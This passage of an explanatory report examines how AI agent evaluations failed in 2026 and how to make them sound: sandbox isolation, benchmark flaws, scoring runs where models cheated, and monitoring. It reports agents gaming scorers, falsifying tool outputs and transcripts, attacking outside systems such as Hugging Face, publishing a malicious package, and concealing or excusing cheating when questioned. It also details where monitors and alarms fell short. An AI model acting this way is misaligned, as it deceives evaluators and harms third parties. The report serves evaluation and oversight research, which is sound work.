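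AISI used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform in early July, according to its list of publications. Such a search is useful against accidental openings like the one at Irregular, but it couldn't have prevented AISI's own incident later that month, because that opening was deliberate.

Reports from inside the companies add to the doubt. On 24 November, Axios published an article, based on more than two dozen sources, about internal fears over models too powerful to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the sources as saying that the most advanced internal models are increasingly difficult, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even during testing. So many sources are hard to dismiss,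 but "contain or control" can refer to a model's behaviour as well as its sandbox, so this doesn't show that any particular kind of isolation has failed.

### Minimum standards

According to Marchand and colleagues, the NCSC advises that a container alone generally doesn't provide a strong security boundary. It recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum for host isolation, with a container inside to remove unnecessary privileges. This is general security advice, and it doesn't cover package mirrors, web caches or what an agent may do online.

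Anthropic's rules for outside partners come closer to a standard for evaluations. The company has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to these rules. The sandbox should have no internet access by default and connect only to the model, with the keys kept outside. Partners should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

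Testing a sandbox with the model it will hold makes sense, because SandboxEscapeBench shows that a sandbox that contained one model may not contain the next. Such a test can't prove that the sandbox is secure, though, because the model may fail to find a flaw in the time allowed or may not try very hard.

One company set these conditions, and following them depends on agreement with it. On 12 October, AISI published its view of the technical practices that frontier AI developers most urgently need and described how it would work with industry to develop them. So AISI, at least, was still working out best practice that autumn.

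### Is internet access worth the risk?

AISI gave its agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. It tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to learn what they could do if someone misused them. A model that fails only because it can't download a common tool will look safer than it is, and a government might be unprepared for what the model can do outside the laboratory. Some evaluations also need outside services. AISI's examples are testing how agents respond to hostile web content and having them work with code repositories or other companies' tools.

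In 8% of the runs in AISI's July challenge, agents took unsanctioned action against people and organisations that hadn't agreed to take part. Such a high rate is hard to justify for a routine measurement.

Live access can also make a test less realistic by putting published solutions within the agent's reach and by revealing who is running the test. AISI found in April that an agent with outside connections could identify the institute as its evaluator despite efforts to hide this. An agent that knows who is testing it may not behave as it would elsewhere.

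Evaluators can supply much of what agents need from the internet without giving them access to it. They can install common tools in advance and provide saved copies of documentation. They can also build imitation companies for agents to attack, though a convincing imitation takes work and models sometimes recognise one. If an agent tries to deceive people, evaluators should use simulated people, even if that makes the test much less realistic.

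Anthropic now decides with its partners, case by case, whether an evaluation of an unreleased model may use the internet, based on whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. This condition is sensible but not enough on its own, because stopping a run after the agent has sent a message or published a package may be too late.

Evaluators could also measure how much realism they lose by closing the connection. They could run the full set of tasks offline, then rerun a small sample with live access while a person approves each outgoing action. If the scores are about the same, the live connection adds risk but very little information. If they differ, the transcripts should show which tools or pages made the difference, and evaluators can add those to the closed version.

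## How should tasks and scores be designed so that a result means something?

A score can be meaningless even if the sandbox is perfectly isolated. If a task is badly designed or broken, an agent may pass without the ability the evaluator wants to measure, or fail despite having it.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions that a benchmark must meet. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. A leaked answer breaks this condition, because an agent can copy it without having the ability. Outcome validity means that the scorer passes the work if and only if the agent has solved the task. Weak tests break this condition, because wrong code can pass them.

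The researchers turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of design and reporting rules based on 17 popular benchmarks, faults that others had reported and their own experience. They applied it to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity, and the creators of eight hadn't acknowledged weaknesses in their design or implementation. The researchers also estimated how far particular flaws could distort a score, including flaws in CVE-Bench, which they used as a separate case study:

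| Benchmark | Flaw | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could replace the tests | A score of 100% without solving any task |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passed the impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, one type of attack | The scorer credited attacks that might not have worked | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench | The tests used too narrow a range of inputs | 31 points too high |
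| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites had changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked model judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |

These figures rest on different kinds of evidence. The SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures are what an agent could gain by exploiting the flaw, and real agents may have gained much less. The KernelBench figure comes from real output, but the kernels came from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, which had already cheated its evaluation, so the figure may not be typical. On OSWorld, 13 of 46 browser tasks (28%) were broken, so the estimate is right only if the agent would have solved every broken task.

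Zhu and colleagues gave each benchmark one point for every rule it met and averaged the points. An average like this can hide a flaw that invalidates a benchmark's results. The perfect score on SWE-Lancer was possible because the benchmark broke a single rule, the one about isolating agents from the answers.

### Hide the answers and score somewhere clean

The expected answers and hidden tests should stay off any machine the agent can use. SWE-Lancer's tests were password-protected but within the agent's reach, and the password didn't stop an agent from replacing them.

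NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes what CAISI recommends after finding cheating in its own records. Evaluators should remove leftover material that gives away the solution, such as a repository's history, and prevent agents from editing anything the scorer uses. They can also add tests that check different values from the ones the agent can see, so that code that only returns stored answers for the visible tests will fail.

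Hidden tests still have to be thorough. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct fix. Flaws in the tests put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order. KernelBench's tests varied the numbers in each input but never its shape or its layout in memory, so they accepted kernels that would have failed on other inputs. Poorly chosen numbers can also hide errors. For example, ReLU, a function common in neural networks, turns every negative number into zero, so a program that always returns zero would pass a test that uses only negative numbers.

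Once the agent stops, the harness should score its work in a fresh environment and make the final comparison outside that environment, as in Houlamy and colleagues' design. Otherwise, leftover data can reveal the answer. For example, KernelBench's harness left correct results in the graphics processor's memory, where the kernel being tested could read them.

### Try a known solution, then try nothing

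Before any agent attempts a task, the evaluator should check that a reference solution passes. If it fails, the task may be impossible, and every agent's failure on it is meaningless. The reference solution should run under the same memory and time limits as the agents, because some of Terminal-Bench's reference solutions reached those limits.

A task can also break after release, as OSWorld's browser tasks did. Rerunning the reference solutions before each evaluation would catch this. Zhu and colleagues prefer to freeze the environment at release so that no task depends on a live website.

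An agent that does nothing should fail. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and in 38% of its airline tasks the customer requests something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

Other attempts that should fail are also worth testing. In another 2% of the airline tasks, the scorer checked only whether the reply contained certain text, so an agent could pass by copying the entire database into its reply. These checks cost very little to run because none of them needs a language model.

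A scorer that rejects empty attempts may still accept cheating, so evaluators also need trial runs with real agents. When Zhu and colleagues ran such trials on CVE-Bench, agents kept succeeding at one type of attack, in which they had to make the target contact a forbidden server. The agents could contact that server themselves, and the scorer counted this as a successful attack. Closing the shortcut lowered their success rate by 10%. It is just as suspicious when capable agents all fail an easy task, because the task may be impossible.

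### Say what is allowed, and let the agent give up

CAISI found that its own prompts were partly at fault. It hadn't told agents on Cybench not to look up flags or walkthroughs, or agents on CVE-Bench that they had to use the specified vulnerability. The CVE-Bench prompt also prohibited looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, which was too strict because human researchers often download the target's source code to study it. An agent that followed this rule closely was at a disadvantage against one that ignored it.

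The new CVE-Bench prompt puts the rules in labelled blocks and leaves out hints. Agents may download the source code but may not look up analyses of the vulnerability, and crashing the server in some other way counts as a failure. CAISI's principle is to state every rule it intends to enforce and no others. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar approach, in which each cybersecurity task has a defined scope and set of rules.

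An unenforced rule can make scores less fair because it holds back only the agents that obey it. NIST suggests discarding runs that break the rules if there are few, and adding an automatic check that marks them as failures if there are many.

The agent also needs a permitted way to report that it can't solve the task. In ImpossibleBench, offering this option sharply reduced cheating by OpenAI's models. The scorer has to distinguish such a report from an empty reply. In some WebArena tasks, the correct answer is that the request can't be met, and the model judging the replies accepted an empty one.

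When a fare rule prevents a change on τ-bench, evaluators could ask the agent to name the rule. They should also publish separate scores for solvable and impossible tasks, because an agent that always gives up will be right about every impossible one.

### Publish the limits and the breakdowns

Because memory and time limits affect scores, evaluators should fix them in advance and publish them with the results. The same applies to internet access. CAISI learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with access while they ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a preferred setting. NIST recommends that benchmark creators specify what agents should have access to, so that everyone runs the same test.

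CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline. In cybersecurity evaluations, it lets agents install packages and visit a list of approved sites. CAISI found in its records that agents used the internet for legitimate purposes, such as reading documentation, and blocking all access would have made them look less capable than they are.

Evaluations should count infrastructure failures separately. On WebArena, rate limits on the benchmark's websites kept agents from finishing some tasks. A scorer that records only passes and failures can't distinguish these cases from wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the harness detect an interrupted service, end the evaluation and tell the user.

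Repeating a broken run is fair if the fault had nothing to do with the agent, such as an outage at the model's developer. It's less fair if the agent caused the breakdown by using too much memory, because the repeat gives it a second chance at a task it was failing. If evaluators publish the number of failures of each kind and what happened to those runs, readers can recalculate the score under a different rule.

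### Three scores from the same runs

Evaluators may catch some agents cheating even in a well-designed evaluation, and they then have to decide how to score those runs. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent passes 40 honestly, passes 15 by cheating and fails 45. Its score is 40% if the cheats count as failures and 55% if they count as passes. Dropping the cheats leaves 40 passes in 85 runs, or 47%.

The evaluator usually wants to know how often the agent would have passed if cheating had been impossible. Reporting 40% assumes that none of the 15 cheated runs would have passed honestly, and reporting 55% assumes that all of them would have. Dropping those runs assumes that they would have passed at the same rate as the other 85, which would mean about seven passes.

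That assumption fails if agents cheat more on hard tasks, as they did in Thaman's experiments and Gui's. Suppose half the runs were on easy tasks and half on hard ones:

| Tasks | Honest passes | Cheats | Failures | Pass rate with cheats dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50 runs) | 36 | 1 | 13 | 73% |
| Hard (50 runs) | 4 | 14 | 32 | 11% |

If the cheated runs had gone like the others of the same difficulty, only about two of the 15 would have passed, and the score would be 42%. Dropping them gives 47% because it removes mostly hard runs, which makes the test easier. An evaluator can correct for this by calculating the pass rate at each level of difficulty and averaging the rates. But if the agent cheated in every run of some task, no honest runs of that task remain.

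The bias can also go the other way. If an agent cheats mainly to save effort on tasks it could solve, its score should be closer to 55%.

The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. A second model that passes 45 of its 100 runs and never cheats would beat the first model by 45% to 40% if cheats count as failures. It would lose if cheats count as passes, which raises the first model's score to 55%, or if the evaluator drops the runs with cheats, which raises it to 47%.

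When cheating is rare, the choice of how to score runs that cheated hardly matters. With one cheat in 100 runs, the highest and lowest possible scores differ by one point. With 15, it is best to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, so that their results are measured instead of assumed.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of the model's time horizon varied about 24-fold depending on the scoring rule. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and estimates each task's length from the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that predicts success from task length.

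The curve gives the chance of success as $1/(1+(t/h)^b)$, where $t$ is the time the task takes a person and $b$ determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

This makes the result very sensitive when a model passes most of the tasks. If $b$ is 1, for simplicity, and the curve gives a 60% chance of success on eight-hour tasks, the horizon is 12 hours. At 80% it would be 32 hours, and at 97% about 259 hours. A few long tasks can therefore change the horizon greatly, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the most informative ones.

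| Treatment of cheating | Score in the 100-run example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as passes | 55% | Over 270 hours | Not given |
| Drop the runs | 47% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

After METR dropped the runs that involved cheating, it had no data for several long tasks, which explains why the interval is very wide. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

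METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the estimates and much of the interval around the lowest one are above that limit. The lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, could also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed would have counted as a legitimate pass.

The estimates were also uncertain for reasons other than cheating. The newsletter Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest estimate. In March, METR (2026) noted that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solved more of its tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

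### What METR used instead

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

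Extrapolating the trend in AI time horizons needs some care. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

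A trend also shows only what to expect from a typical new model. It can't rule out that this one is exceptional, which is the most important thing for a safety test to detect. The benchmark scores could in principle rule that out, but they came from the company whose model METR was assessing, and METR's report doesn't say whether anyone had checked them for cheating.

OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and didn't change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

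METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, and OpenAI had detected and reported other misbehaviour, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found this model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. This could mean that it was less aware of the tests, or that it was aware but didn't say so. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

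### When a safety decision depends on the score

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. METR judged from several kinds of evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't meet this threshold and couldn't fully automate AI research. That judgement would have been much harder to defend if the threshold had been a number of hours.

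Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would depend on how METR scored cheating. The model would need the safeguards if METR counted cheats as passes or excluded them, but not if METR counted them as failures.

Counting cheats as failures makes sense for a customer who wants honest work. For a safety threshold, the same rule could make a dangerous model look safe, because getting past a scorer can take skill and the model may also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheats as passes could make a model look more dangerous than it is, since it might cross the threshold only by finding bugs in the test.

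A cautious developer could act on the upper end of the confidence interval. If that is 11,400 hours, the developer would treat the model as having crossed almost any threshold. This is reasonable if the resulting safeguard is minor, such as extra monitoring, but much harder to justify if it means halting development. The developer should decide before the test which scoring rule applies and what happens if the result is inconclusive, because afterwards it is easy to pick the rule that permits a release.

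Even with better scoring, a model can become too capable for the tasks to measure its limits. To show that a model is below a threshold, an evaluator needs tasks that the model honestly fails. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It again relied on trends and limited information from the developer, and judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

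METR's later evaluations used fewer tasks. METR (2026) had ten business days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It states that it wasn't checking whether the model complied with any threshold. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on one task, a competition to train a small language model quickly, together with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

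One alternative is to look at what models are doing inside the company. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, and no benchmark score can settle whether it has been met. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

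METR studied the question with extensive access to Anthropic's internal information, but uncertainty remained. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers, so outside readers can't easily check the conclusions.

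Evaluators can be unsure whether a threshold has been crossed without being unsure about the danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed this threshold. The threshold is an early warning, so a developer can cross it while the risk is still low.

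According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it. A threshold that takes expectations into account lets a developer act before any test result is clear, but it also makes the decision depend heavily on the developer's own forecast.

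## Can monitoring catch tampering?

An evaluator can score a cheat as a failure only if somebody notices it. Evaluators can look for cheating in several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | What the agent admits to, and whether it calls that wrong | Whatever the agent leaves out or excuses | After the run |
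| Chain of thought | Plans and reasons | Actions the agent takes without writing about them | Before an action, if a monitor reads it live |
| Transcript read by a person | Actions in their context | Most runs, because reading is slow | Hours to months after the run |
| Transcript read by a model | Actions in every run | Cheats that the model misjudges | During or after the run |
| Host and network records | What programs did and what left the sandbox | The reason for it, and cheating that looks like normal work | Soon after the activity starts, if someone is watching |
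| Planted alarms | Contact with something no honest run needs | Cheating that never touches the alarm | Immediately |

### What agents admit and what they write

The easiest check is to ask the agent. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

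An agent's answers can also depend on who it thinks will read them. Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the run in which it had published a malicious package. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. An admission can help the evaluator decide what to investigate, but a denial is very weak evidence that the agent did no harm.

Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one model reads another's reasoning and flags problems, can catch a plan before the agent carries it out, but only if the agent writes the plan down. AISI found that models often didn't reason about their cheating in writing. Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes for each action, and it rarely wrote any for the action that AISI classified as cheating. AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from this analysis because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

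Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A live monitor would be most useful in these cases.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were much more open. At least 20% of those that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and they often wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer. They didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought.

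That explanation fits earlier research. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model against a monitor produced reasoning that evaded the monitor. Developers who want to keep the reasoning informative therefore avoid rewarding or punishing it, but they can still reward or punish it by accident. Anthropic discovered that misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on the chain of thought. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month, partly to fix this. Outside evaluators usually cannot check whether a model's training included such mistakes.

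### Reading the transcripts

People can judge an action in context, but they can't read everything. Many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were millions of tokens long. AISI warns that checking for cheating slows its evaluations, and that pressure to keep up with faster model releases could leave outside evaluators without enough time to check properly.

Monitoring models can read every run, but the agent's own words can mislead them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that explanatory text around a cheat can make a model judge less likely to recognise it. Järviniemi and colleagues are similarly concerned that Mythos 5's invalid justifications for its actions could make monitoring harder.

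Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. The cybersecurity filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and the filters in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. A set of monitors that read the chain of thought after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claim that its environment was simulated as true.

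These results cover only a few incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. The result for the cybersecurity filters is also less useful to evaluators than it looks, because the filters block hacking in general and evaluators switch them off to measure how well a model can hack. A monitor for such a test must be given the rules of the exercise so that it can distinguish an attack on the permitted target from an attack on anything else.

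Some evaluators could have one monitor read everything and another read only the actions and tool outputs. The second monitor would miss the agent's plans, but it also wouldn't be swayed by the agent's justifications for its actions.

### What a good monitor still misses

Suppose that agents cheat in 100 of 1,000 runs. A monitor catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 clean runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
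|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Two thirds of the flagged runs involve cheating, and the monitor misses another 10 cheating runs. If all 10 received passing scores, they could raise the agent's score by up to one percentage point.

The monitor flags 13.5% of the runs, which overstates the true cheating rate of 10%. If people check every flag and correctly reject the 45 false ones, the rate becomes 9%, which is a lower bound on the true rate. Evaluators should therefore publish both kinds of error along with a cheating rate, which AISI didn't do.

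A flag from the same monitor is much weaker evidence when cheating is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs involve cheating, the monitor catches 9 and wrongly flags about 50, so only about 15% of its flags are right. Reviewers who keep seeing false alarms may start to dismiss correct flags. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where monitors flagged faulty training environments and human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the flags, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

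If a second monitor had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently of the first, only one of the original 100 cheats would go undetected, but together the two would wrongly flag about 88 clean runs instead of 45. Two models that read the same transcript will probably miss many of the same cheats, so a second check is more valuable if it uses different evidence, such as network records.

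### Where to keep the records

A monitor also depends on the transcript being accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained some false tool output, though every case they saw was a small, obvious test.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. But the outside researchers saw false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. OpenAI may mean that no agent altered the stored logs, even though some of the output was already false when the harness recorded it. Neither report explains the difference.

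During the run, evaluators should copy records to a location where the agent can't write. This protects the records from later changes, but it can't correct an output that was false when it arrived. To detect false outputs, evaluators need a separate record of what the programs did, made by the host outside the sandbox. If the host's record and the transcript disagree, someone should review the run before anyone uses its score.

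Weaker records made the Hugging Face investigation harder. Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because containers had restarted. They had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it couldn't reconstruct these in the time available, so they estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They wouldn't have needed estimates if the harness had timestamped each action using a clock outside the sandbox.

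Agents may also have altered their message board before OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July. By 19 July, they had gained administrator rights on a cluster that ran the service. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages, and think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, but they couldn't rule this out because they had no transcripts from 19 July.

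### Alerts and missed signs in 2026

Host and network monitoring did catch dangerous activity in 2026, but usually late, and one early alert didn't lead anyone to stop the run.

OpenAI's early alert on 27 June was about scanning by agents in an ExploitGym run. Scanning is normal in a hacking test, so this kind of alert is easy to explain away. At the same time, responders found a message board, which was much stranger because each agent was supposed to be working alone.

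Another OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Somebody had to connect the reports and pass them to a person with the authority to act, and more alerts wouldn't have fixed that.

OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought, but mainly in its staff's everyday coding work rather than in research runs such as ExploitGym. Unusual requests involving accounts and permissions triggered the 19 July alert that finally led OpenAI to shut down the benchmark.

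AISI responded faster once it had an alert. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found its malicious change to a public software project. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

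But the agents' unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected it only afterward, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation in real time. AISI might have taken longer to notice if the agent hadn't used Tor, because internet access was allowed and a visit to an ordinary website wouldn't necessarily have looked suspicious. AISI has since improved its monitoring.

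Anthropic's incidents set off no such alarm. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally had automated systems review a sample of transcripts afterwards. In July, it searched its records for agents that had reached the internet. It used an AI agent for the search because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed the set of transcripts that included the January attack by an early version of Opus 4.6, so the attack went unnoticed for about seven months.

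Anthropic began its later, much broader search by scanning every transcript for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Scanning every transcript is less likely to leave out a whole group of runs than letting an agent decide where to look. The scan can still miss an incident that leaves none of the chosen signs, and the model that reads the flagged transcripts can misjudge them.

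OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim after studying the attack in detail, and it doesn't report how often the monitor raises false alarms. A page also helps only if the person who receives it stops the run. OpenAI's staff had a relevant alert two weeks before the breach and let the evaluation continue.

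OpenAI makes a similar claim about a tool in its coding product that has a second model review any action needing extra permissions before the agent can take it. In preliminary tests, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. It could stop an attack instead of just reporting it, but these tests were also retrospective.

### Planted alarms

OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys placed where an agent might look if it goes out of bounds, such as a login that belongs to no real service. An agent doing its assigned task has no reason to use the login, so an alarm is strong evidence that something is wrong. The alarm is immediate and doesn't depend on interpreting the agent's reasoning. But a tripwire detects only agents that touch it, and an agent that copies a solution from the project's history may never do so. OpenAI hasn't published results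 showing how well its tripwires work.

Evaluators can use impossible tasks, like those in ImpossibleBench, to detect cheating on the score itself. They could mix a few into an ordinary benchmark without counting them toward the score. Anthropic has added a hacking task with no permitted solution to the tests it runs before releasing a model.

Impossible tasks can detect tampering, but they also seem to encourage it. Anthropic tells outside partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't. Deliberately impossible tasks therefore belong in a tightly closed sandbox, with someone watching.

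### Who may stop a run, and how fast?

OpenAI's new rules address part of what went wrong in June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Monitors should now notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and whoever is on call may end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

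If each step takes the full half hour, an agent can keep working for an hour after the monitor has detected a problem. A one-hour response would have been fast enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, where agents took almost 13 hours to get from one server to administrator access across several groups of machines. It would have been too slow for Mythos 5's malicious package, which 15 systems ran in about an hour. Once an agent has published a package or sent someone a message, stopping the run can't undo it.

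The monitor has to stop actions like these before they run. Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's rules for outside partners call for continuous monitoring of an agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

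If the monitor ends runs automatically, its mistakes will cut short clean runs, 45 of them in the earlier example. If the runs it wrongly flags are mostly unusual but honest approaches, the evaluator would lose some of the agent's most inventive work, and the agent's score would be lower. Freezing the sandbox until a person has looked at it avoids most of this loss, but the evaluator has to allow for the delay in any time limit.

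When OpenAI published its rules in August, it was still building a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page. Until that system works, an unanswered page can leave the agent running. A safer rule would pause the run when the alert goes out and require a person to restart it. These pauses would be disruptive if the monitor often raises false alarms, so the rule makes most sense for the severe alerts that already page someone at night.

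Stopping one agent may not be enough, because thousands of agents were working on ExploitGym at once and many shared what they had found. OpenAI is building tools that can halt every run of a particular evaluation, or every agent of a particular type. It is also defining which teams must respond and who can decide to pause runs, isolate systems or restart them. On 27 June, the responders knew which evaluation was causing the scanning, so clearer authority might have mattered more than better tools.

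### What outside investigators can add

Outside investigators can check a company's account of an incident, but only after the damage is done, and they usually depend on the company for evidence. Wijk and colleagues began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a larger, overlapping set of 1,196. They significantly expanded and revised their report as a result. They could ask OpenAI for data but couldn't search its systems themselves.

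Greenblatt notes in a summary of the investigation that it did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes are. The investigators' report therefore does not show that the new monitor would have paged anyone before the breach.

The investigators also had trouble monitoring their own AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these mistakes but expect that others remain.

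OpenAI also restricted what the researchers could publish. Their private report included more than 100 direct quotations from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased others. The researchers also disclose that they worried their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who need a company's goodwill to get access have a reason to soften their criticism of it.

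In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team was getting much broader access, similar to an employee's, and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic states that evaluators need expertise in how evaluations can go wrong and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Jurkovic and colleagues, who didn't have this access for their METR review, expect different terms in future.

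With this kind of access, investigators could look for evidence that a company hadn't thought to give them. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' judgement, because Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that it can't publish all the relevant information.
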